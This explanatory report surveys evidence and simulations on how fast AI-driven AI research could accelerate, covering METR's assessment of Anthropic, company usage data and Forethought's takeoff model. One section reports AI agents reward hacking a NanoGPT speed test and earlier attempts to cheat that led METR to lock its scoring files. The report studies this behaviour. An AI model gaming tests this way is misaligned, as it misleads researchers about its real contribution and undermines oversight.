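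The failures people fear most in a takeoff are harder to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even well-meaning AI systems could produce convincing safety research with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then release a dangerous model while believing it was safe. Better scores on known problems wouldn't reveal these errors and could make developers overconfident.

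### When a better score isn't better research

Agents can also raise a score in ways that defeat its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. On NanoGPT, one agent stopped training as soon as the model first reached the target. Another stopped updating part of the network when the model was close to the target. Both tricks reduced the recorded time, but the contest's maintainer would have rejected them as too closely fitted to that target. He judged that about 70 percent of the agents' ideas were worth adopting, but those ideas accounted for only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and about half of GPT-5.5's.

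This was after METR had made cheating harder. Agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the test, so METR put the timer and the scoring in files the agents couldn't edit and checked that each run began with an untrained model. A similar gap exists in ordinary programming. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject roughly half the AI-written code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark.

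If the inflated share stayed the same from one model to the next, comparisons between models would still be accurate. But if newer models got better at exploiting flaws in the tests, the scores would exaggerate how much each generation adds to research. METR dealt with this by rerunning every apparent improvement at least 40 times and asking an expert which ones to keep. That is practical for training runs that take 90 seconds, but not for runs that take months.

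None of these experiments measured how much one generation of AI contributes to the next. Nobody trained a new Opus with the code that Opus 4.8 had improved and then tested whether the new model was a better researcher. The closest thing to such a result is OpenAI's claim in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on the models doesn't mention this.

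### The missing trial

The calculation from the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on the percentage increase in research effort from each extra point. Cunningham and colleagues say that existing studies provide almost no evidence on this, because they compare working with AI to working without it. They ask for a randomised trial of the benefit of extra capability. An AI company could run one by randomly assigning different models to the same researchers for different projects and comparing what they achieved.

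The models should be several points apart. Opus 4.8 scores only one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would raise research effort by 15 percent at the threshold and by 9 percent at the current rough estimate. METR's 2025 trial was too imprecise to distinguish a 15 percent gain from a 9 percent one, since its 95 percent interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent. If the models were eight points apart, the stronger one would roughly triple research effort at the threshold and double it at the current estimate. A trial as precise as METR's could then estimate the gain per point to within about two percentage points.

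A third model, between the other two, would show whether the gain per point was rising. Researchers might also be more willing to take part than they were in METR's second trial, because they would have some AI help on every project.

Under the apple-picking model, if a researcher improved a piece of code with the stronger AI model and then continued with the weaker one, the weaker one would find fewer easy gains left. Each project should therefore start from its own copy of the same code. Projects should also last for weeks, because a two-day trial would mostly measure how quickly each AI model found the easy gains.

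To measure research output, the company would do best to count the improvements that still worked in larger training runs, as judged by experts who didn't know which model had helped. Lines of code or completed tasks would be easier to count but would miss the failures of judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found. Every project should have the same budget for experiments, so that the trial shows what better AI adds when the supply of chips is fixed.

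## Measurements from AI companies and public capability trends

Nobody has published a trial like that. The closest substitute is the data AI companies collect about their own work, which covers real research at full scale. Most of this data shows the share of the work that AI does, but the speed of a takeoff depends on how much faster research goes as a result.

### How much of the work AI does

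In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not used, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

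*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

The index is useful because it covers research as well as programming, and repeating it could show whether people are handing over harder work. But Anthropic's own model does the rating, and outsiders can't check the records. The result also depends on where the line between AL3 and AL4 falls. At least 64 percent of the work was at AL3 in August. If much of it were only just below AL4, a small improvement in Claude could more than double the share it "leads".

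Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's codebase. In May 2026 it wrote more than 80 percent. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the share was above 90 percent by September 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing. Anthropic put the code merged per engineer per day at eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 and more than 45 times the 2024 level in the third.

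These figures can rise without research going any faster. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day, as she always has, and Claude adds 900 lines of tools that nobody would otherwise have built. AI's share is then 90 percent and output is ten times as high, but her original work takes as long as before. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but without Claude the company would probably not have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so they don't amount to four years of progress.

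### What staff report

The fourfold speed-up that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calculation comes from a poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The poll covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the extra work they took on because they had AI. Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

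By October, employees using Anthropic's best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR reviewed the answers and considered them very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this was partly because people put little effort into answering the informal Slack polls, and partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

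In a survey of AI users in May 2026, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. Speed is how much less time a task takes, and value is how much more useful the person's work is to their team. If AI lets a researcher draw six charts in the time one used to take, the speed gain on charts is sixfold, but the gain in value is much smaller if the team needed only one. Surveys that ask only about speed can therefore overstate how much AI helps, especially when people spend more time on whatever AI does quickly. They can also miss cases where AI makes more valuable work possible.

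### Why heavy use of AI can go with modest acceleration

Anthropic explains part of the gap with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI speeds up one part of a process, the remaining parts limit the overall gain. If writing code takes 30 percent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.37 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the project would go only about 1.43 times as fast. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and that staff have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

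Experiments and training runs also limit the gain. Based on figures from earlier sections, quadrupling training compute each year adds about 9 points a year to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and tripling algorithmic efficiency each year adds about 7. More productive researchers speed up only the algorithmic improvements. The table shows the estimated effect on total progress for two possible weights for labour in research effort. The estimates assume that algorithms improve in proportion to research effort and that compute for both experiments and training keeps growing at its old rates.

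| Staff productivity | Total progress if labour has a weight of one third | Total progress if labour has a weight of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (reported in March) | 1.3 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| 6 times (reported with Mythos 5) | 1.4 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast |
| 12 times (reported in October) | 1.6 times as fast | 2.1 times as fast |

So by this rough calculation, even if staff were four times as productive in March, progress might have been only 30 or 40 percent faster. Employees and outside sceptics could therefore both have been right about the same company.

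OpenAI's data raise similar problems. The hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute used for internal coding, mentioned earlier, measures an input. A share that grows a hundredfold must have started at 1 percent or less, so the growth figure makes the change look larger than the share alone would. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities.

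In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam concluded from OpenAI's results on real research tasks that the length of task its models could handle had stayed flat. If Naam is right, AI-written code at OpenAI rose steeply without the models becoming able to do longer research tasks. This is possible because research requires judgement as well as programming.

### Anthropic's reported doubling

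A better measure would show how fast the models themselves are improving. Anthropic has committed to tracking this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. One threshold concerns "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause.

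Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. The private version's central estimate was just under twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall speed-up was more than twofold. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR later judged that the public version understated the acceleration.

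In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts that card's estimate at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7.

METR published its own estimate on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

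The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the ECI, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR could include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. These models make it harder to believe that there was a single jump with Mythos and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could argue for that view.

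A one-time jump in scores can look like a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Suppose scores normally rise 15 points a year, and one discovery adds an extra 14 points one year. Progress that year looks almost twice as fast, but the next year's gain is 15 points again. A one-time jump like this is hard to rule out with only twelve months of data, even if the data cover several new models.

METR's result also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that reasonable alternatives gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's own earlier estimates were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warned that the index covers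 tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the earlier period might have been unusually slow.

### How much of the doubling was due to AI

METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but called that number very uncertain. If progress was twice as fast and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, progress would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI sped it up by a factor of about 1.7. The same calculation gives a factor of 1.2 for METR's low figure of 1.3 and a factor of 2.1 for its high figure of 3.

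METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but thought factors besides AI had probably contributed to it in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez mentions hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as possible triggers, though none of these would explain why the acceleration lasted.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that AI was speeding up research but it was hard to say exactly how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him defending the redactions on the grounds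 that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster.

METR's judgement still deserves more weight than a company's announcement. METR saw the unredacted data and took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of Claude. According to thezvi, it also hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

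Five days after METR's report, Anthropic said the same in an amended stock-market filing. But Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Both can be true because the policy counts expected progress. The filing therefore adds little to METR's measurement.

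Anthropic could also go on improving its models at twice the old rate without the rate rising further, so a doubled rate isn't necessarily a self-sustaining acceleration. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

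### Public capability trends

Public benchmarks are less detailed than company data, but anyone can inspect them, and they cover every major developer. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 percent faster than the earlier rate of eight. Using data up to September 2026, it later estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress in the best public models therefore sped up once, more than two years ago, and has been fairly steady since.

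Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures of capability. It fitted several curves to past data, including a straight line and a curve that steepens over time, and compared how well each predicted held-back results. This is a fairer test than comparing how well the curves fit the whole history, because a flexible curve can fit random variation. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models.

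The steady ECI trend is consistent with METR's finding about Anthropic because Epoch tracks the best public model from any company, while METR followed one company and included models it hadn't released. A company can speed up by catching up with its rivals, without moving the frontier. Public data can also lag behind private progress by months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026.

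METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, has also been growing faster. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Anthropic later put the recent doubling time at about four months.

Anthropic illustrates this with three of its models. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks. A year later, Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks. The horizon doubled about 4.5 times in the first year and three times in the second. Both rates are well above the old rate of 1.7 doublings a year, but these figures don't show growth still speeding up. METR's January figure for Sonnet 3.7 was one hour, which would make the two years almost equal. A modest revision to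 one model's figure can therefore determine whether growth seems to be slowing down.

The measure also has an upper limit. METR could say only that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is near the longest that METR's tasks can measure. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that longer tasks are increasingly expensive to create and check, and that the estimates nearest the limit are the noisiest.

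In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used Anthropic's capability index to estimate a time horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos, which is longer than METR's longest task, at 30 hours. He suggested using the horizon for 80 percent success instead, since it is shorter and still within the range of METR's tasks. He expected it to be about six hours for Mythos, which would amount to six months of progress in two months. For Opus 4.6, the 80 percent horizon was on the earlier trend or slightly below it.

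If time horizons double every four months, a model with a 16-hour horizon would be followed eight months later by one with a 64-hour horizon. METR can't use its tasks to tell a 64-hour horizon from a 100-hour one. The best-known public measure of AI's ability to work alone therefore became unreliable in 2026, when the acceleration inside Anthropic would have been most visible.

### Several causes of the same bend

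Even a clear acceleration doesn't reveal its own cause. Consider an invented index that rises eight points a year. Training compute doubles every year and contributes 4.5 points, and better algorithms contribute the other 3.5. The index then starts rising 16 points a year. At least three things could have happened:

- Companies spent more, and training compute began growing almost sevenfold a year instead of twofold.
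- Researchers discovered a new method, such as training models to reason at length, that added eight points in the first year.
- AI began helping with research and made algorithmic progress 3.3 times as fast.

A chart of the index would look the same in each case. Telling the cases apart requires knowing how the inputs changed and how long the faster progress lasted.

| Cause | Growth of staff, compute and spending | Later trend |
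|---|---|---|
| More spending | Speeds up | Slows when spending growth slows |
| A new method | Need not change | Returns to the old rate once the easy gains run out |
| AI feedback | Need not change | Stays faster, and may speed up again with each generation of models |

The causes can also overlap. Reasoning models raised benchmark scores directly, but they also made AI much more useful to programmers, which probably strengthened the feedback. Better AI also brings in money for chips. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024. Extra compute bought with that revenue is partly a result of better AI, but it isn't evidence that AI could sustain the acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. In Burtsev's model, progress that depends on growing spending can be very fast without amplifying itself.

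The acceleration in 2024 is therefore weak evidence of AI feedback. AI gave researchers little measurable help at the time, and reasoning models are a simpler explanation. If feedback had been driving progress since then, the ECI trend should also have become steeper as models improved. Progress within companies may have accelerated too recently to affect the public data.

### The pattern that would favour feedback

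The clearest sign of feedback would be progress that keeps speeding up while staff, compute and spending grow no faster than before. For example, if *r* is 1 and efficiency starts to grow fivefold a year while these inputs still triple, something else is raising research output.

Anthropic's figures fit part of this pattern. Its staff grew more than fivefold in the 21 months to September 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite two- to threefold annual growth for Anthropic and OpenAI between 2022 and 2024, so hiring doesn't seem to have sped up much. As mentioned above, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute.

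But final training runs may use only a small part of a company's research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that these runs used 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments used the other 90 percent. If Anthropic's experimental compute began growing faster in 2025, its models could have improved faster without any help from AI. A convincing public case for feedback would need to include figures for experimental compute.

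Spending on AI to do research has grown faster. Valued at the prices customers pay, Anthropic's internal use of Claude passed the company's monthly staff costs in April 2026 and rose more than 250-fold between January and September. Some of that increase could reflect higher prices for better models. What the rest implies about takeoff depends on its cause. If Anthropic used more chips to run many more copies of the same model, that growth can't continue on a fixed stock of chips. If better models got more research out of each chip, the gain came from the kind of feedback that could drive a software intelligence explosion. Separating these effects requires data on the chips used to run Claude as well as the value of its work.

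Timing would also help distinguish feedback from other causes of faster progress. If AI is speeding up AI research, progress should get faster some months after staff begin using a more capable model, and again after the next one. The gains should be largest where AI is most useful, such as in making training code run faster, and smaller in work that depends on human judgement or large experiments. Faster growth in computing would probably help more evenly. If several companies sped up at different times, each after adopting its own best internal model, a single shared discovery would be a less likely explanation.

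Deliberate delays will make these patterns harder to see. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Scores might therefore rise more slowly in 2027 even if the feedback were as strong as before, and someone who ignored the delays could mistake the slowdown for evidence of a bottleneck.

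The 14-day wait could also provide evidence. For two weeks, staff will know that a better model exists but have to do capabilities research with the old one. Anthropic could compare their output in those two weeks with their output in the following weeks, using the same measures and allowing time to learn the new model. The comparison wouldn't be randomised, and two weeks is too short for most research projects. But it would measure the gain in research output from one model to the next, and repeating it with each new model would show whether that gain was growing.

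## Simulations and expert forecasts of takeoff speed

A government deciding whether to prepare early for a hard takeoff needs to know how likely one is, and no single trial or trend can show that. People have tried to get a probability by running simulations that combine estimates of research returns, compute and other inputs, or by asking experts.

### Davidson's first model

Later simulations build on the one Tom Davidson described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023). Ajeya Cotra had already estimated how much training compute advanced AI would need by comparing it with the human brain. Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, summarises his method in its *AI Futures Model* (2025).

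Davidson's model divided research on software and hardware into many tasks. As effective training compute grew, AI could do more of these tasks, which sped up the research and raised effective compute further. The length of the takeoff therefore depended heavily on the gap in effective compute between AI that could do 20 percent of the tasks and AI that could do them all. Nobody had measured this gap, but invented figures can illustrate its effect. If effective compute grew tenfold a year without any feedback, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take four years and crossing a 100-fold gap would take two.

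### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, starts at the point where AI can do all the research at an AI company. They define this as replacing each researcher with 30 AI systems that are as capable as that person and work 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. The stock of chips stays fixed. Nobody pauses to check that the AI is safe, so the results describe what would happen if a company went as fast as it could.

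The first input is how much faster software would improve as soon as AI took over the work. Five AI researchers estimated that overall progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Software normally accounts for about half of progress but would have to supply all of this increase, so it would have to improve 10 times as fast. When the researchers estimated the gain from each source separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, the result was 28 times as fast. A simple growth formula gave 15. Forethought chose a cautious range of 2 to 32, centred on 8, partly because weaker AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

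The second input is *r*, the returns to research. Forethought started with the estimate for computer vision and adjusted it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for methods that suit ever larger training runs | 1.7 |
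| Good ideas get harder to find before full automation | 1.2 |

The range is 0.4 to 3.6, from a third of the final figure to three times it. That gives a roughly 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate after the initial speed-up.

The third input is how much software could improve before reaching its limits. Forethought guessed that the first AI able to do all the research would take about 10,000 times as much computing to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. It then guessed how far AI could surpass the brain, which takes in little data for its size and spends much of its time on irrelevant things. Together, these guesses imply that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten, equal to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate. Forethought acknowledges that such gains would be much bigger than any on record.

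A fourth input is how much researchers get in each other's way when many work at once. The simulation runs many times, each time with a random value for each input from its range. The share of runs with a given result serves as the probability of that result.

With every input at its middle value, the formulas imply that software's first doubling takes about 11 days. Later doublings get slightly faster for four or five months, then slow down because *r* falls as software approaches its limits. Software makes roughly four years of progress in the first twelve months.

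A year of progress here means the amount made in a year at the recent overall rate, with both software and compute improving. Only software improves in the simulation, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software gains.

| Version of the model | 3 years of progress within a year | 10 years within a year | 3 years within four months | 10 years within four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
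| Main version | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| Training runs must get shorter as progress speeds up | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| AI speeds up research gradually before full automation | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

For comparison, getting from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took about three years. Another gain of that size, starting from AI that already matched top researchers, would probably produce clearly superhuman systems in many fields. But it might not take AI far beyond people at everything, so the 57 percent isn't the probability of a hard takeoff.

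Of the inputs, *r* has the largest effect on progress in the first year. With the other inputs at their middle values, raising the initial speed-up from 2 to 32 increases first-year progress from about one year's worth to about six. Raising *r* from 0.4 to 3.6 increases it from about one to about ten. The distance to the limits matters mainly for extreme outcomes, since software that reaches its limits after six years of progress can't make ten.

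The adjustment for experimental compute may be the weakest step in the estimate of *r*. Forethought lowers *r* only from 4 to 3 at this step, while Ho and Whitfill's calculation would divide it by three. With Forethought's other adjustments unchanged, the final figure would then be about 0.5, and progress would slow after the initial speed-up.

### How short a cycle can get

At the top of Forethought's range for *r*, software would double in about an hour or less at its fastest. A company probably could not design, test and deploy a better AI system that quickly. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that models of this kind leave out the length of the development cycle, which Burtsev's model includes. He expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers cannot shorten the cycle any further.

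Ord also shows that the usual equations leave out growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. This happens when the speed of improvement is proportional to capability times its logarithm. In the Jones law, by contrast, faster-than-exponential growth always reaches infinity in finite time. Growth of the kind Ord describes could still be too fast for governments to follow, so ruling out infinite growth doesn't rule out a hard takeoff.

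### The AI Futures Project's model

Forethought treats better software as equivalent to more AI researchers. The AI Futures Project considers this an unnatural measure and focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. In its model, compute keeps growing while AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researcher's taste, and finally improves itself until it is superintelligent. The project defines a superintelligent AI as one whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all mental tasks, is twice their lead over the median professional.

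The last stage depends mainly on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. With Eli Lifland's middle estimates, better taste alone doesn't keep up, and each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the one before. In the earlier model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take about 17 months in the *AI 2027* model and 45 months with Lifland's estimates.

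Most of this difference comes from one input, the rate at which AI's taste improves. The project estimated it from how quickly AI had gone from weak to strong human performance at other skills. The uncertainty is large enough that the doublings still got faster in 38 percent of simulations.

In December 2025, the model gave a 26 percent chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43 percent chance within three. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

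The AI Futures Project changed the model again in 2026 so that it simulates the training run that turns a software improvement into a better AI system. This change makes very fast takeoffs less likely. A forthcoming study by P-Zero Research also led Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly taste improves. In the preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research on tasks with checkable answers. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought real research might involve delays missing from the model, so he gave a 25 percent chance that takeoff would last at least six months whatever the simulation showed.

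### The projection of September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a much simpler projection. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Davidson. The projection uses Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research, which have central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck emerged, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

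The calculation uses the Jones law with the averages of the three estimates, which are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The growth rate of software rises in proportion to *A*^0.39, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the current doubling time for training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months.

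The arithmetic is correct, but the result is very sensitive to assumptions that the calculation leaves out or takes from rough data.

| Change to the calculation | Time until progress is ten times as fast as at the start |
|---|---|
| None | about 17 months |
| Progress is already 8 times as fast when full automation begins | about 2 months |
| λ is 0.6, with the same *r* | about 3 years |
| Experimental compute is fixed and labour has a weight of one third | never, because progress slows down |

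The second row uses Forethought's middle estimate for the initial speed-up. Chan and colleagues assume no such speed-up, although they estimate that one leading company's chips could run AI systems equivalent to at least two million researchers. That estimate is rough, because it treats the text an AI model produces in an eight-hour test as a full day of a researcher's work.

The last row matters most. The calculation explicitly leaves out limits on compute and data. With experimental compute included in Cobb–Douglas form, progress accelerates only if labour's weight is above 72 percent. Ho and Whitfill's figures from OpenAI's spending imply about 33 percent. Even without this problem, two of the three 90 percent intervals for *r* include values below 1. The year and a half therefore shows what the feedback could do under favourable conditions and is a poor central forecast.

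### Guesses inside the models

Some of the most important inputs are guesses. Forethought based its initial speed-up partly on five researchers' answers, and no expert has experience of working with 900 times as much labour. Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily help. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model had 33 parameters. Changing just the one that controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters, which makes its assumptions easier to check, but the measurements needed to test them are still missing.

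The modellers largely accept this criticism. Forethought calls its work a back-of-the-envelope calculation and doesn't trust the exact numbers. It defends the looser conclusion that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now, and might be more than ten times as fast, but wouldn't be thirty times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. The AI Futures Project says it guessed many of its model's values, but argues that forecasters without a model make similar guesses in their heads, where other people can't inspect them.

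This is a good reason to build simulations, especially to find out which inputs are worth measuring, but not to rely on any one percentage. Forethought's estimate of the chance of ten years of progress within a year rises from 18 to 32 percent in the gradual version, which also uses more optimistic values for *r* and the distance to the limits.

### When AI arrives and how fast it then improves

Many expert forecasts are about when AI will reach some level of ability, which is a different question from takeoff speed. Lermen (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Someone could agree with Clark and still expect a chip shortage to slow progress afterwards.

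The probability of a fast takeoff by a certain date depends on the answers to both questions. If there were a 60 percent chance of full automation by the end of 2028, and then a 57 percent chance of three years of progress within a year, the chance of both would be about 34 percent. For ten years of progress within a year, it would be about 11 percent. Multiplying the probabilities this way ignores any connection between when automation arrives and how fast progress is afterward. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, early automation tends to go with a fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo isn't sure that is right, because a later takeoff could begin with far more chips available.

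In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of all occupations was 2116. The wording of the questions probably explains much of this gap, since a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. The gap should therefore not be read as a forecast of a 69-year takeoff.

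METR asked about speed more directly in a 2025 pilot study. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 8 percent. Forethought's 57 percent assumes full automation, so these numbers don't necessarily conflict with it. Someone who accepted that figure but gave full automation a 35 percent chance of happening in time would also arrive at about 20 percent.

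Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and industry for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. These researchers had thought about the question at length, and they were divided too. Interviews like these are better for learning why people disagree than for estimating a probability.

### Track records

Forecasts of when AI will arrive have been wrong in both directions. Davidson's 2023 model predicted AGI in 2040, but compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected. With newer data, the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. In 2020, Cotra's median forecast for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution was 2050, and she too now expects faster progress. In the other direction, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level intelligence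 by 2010.

The *AI 2027* forecasters have changed their minds twice. Their first model gave median dates of 2027 to 2028 for an AI that could outperform a company's best programmers. In December 2025, they moved those dates about three to five years later, mainly because they corrected the model, which had wrongly ignored diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug. In 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in the original scenario. At 75 percent of that pace, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027, much closer to the first forecast than to the revised one. However, the scenario's prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 seems to have been wrong.

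Pachocki predicted that OpenAI would have an AI research intern by late 2026, and the company announced one that September. He also expects a fully automated research system by 2028. Insiders like Pachocki know about results that outsiders haven't seen, but they can also influence what their companies build and when they declare success.

Forecasts of what happens after full automation are untested because no company has reached that point. Kokotajlo trusts his group's model less on takeoff speed than on dates. He also thinks disputes about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than better estimates of the inputs. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled makes the superforecasters' 8 percent look low. However, the finding covers only one company, and a doubling is well short of a threefold acceleration.

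### How much the forecasts share

Agreement between these forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them share sources. Davidson helped write three of the works discussed here. Clark and Pachocki gave their own forecasts and also signed the September paper. Forethought based part of its initial speed-up on interviews and estimates made for *AI 2027*, and thanked Lifland for reviewing its paper. Both Forethought and Chan and colleagues used estimates of *r* that came from counting authors on research papers.

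The AI Futures Project has tried to reduce this problem by using three methods to predict when coding will be automated, based on time horizons, AI companies' revenue and how much more productive AI makes programmers. The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. Revenue and time horizons are separate measurements, so the agreement is some evidence that the dates are right. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

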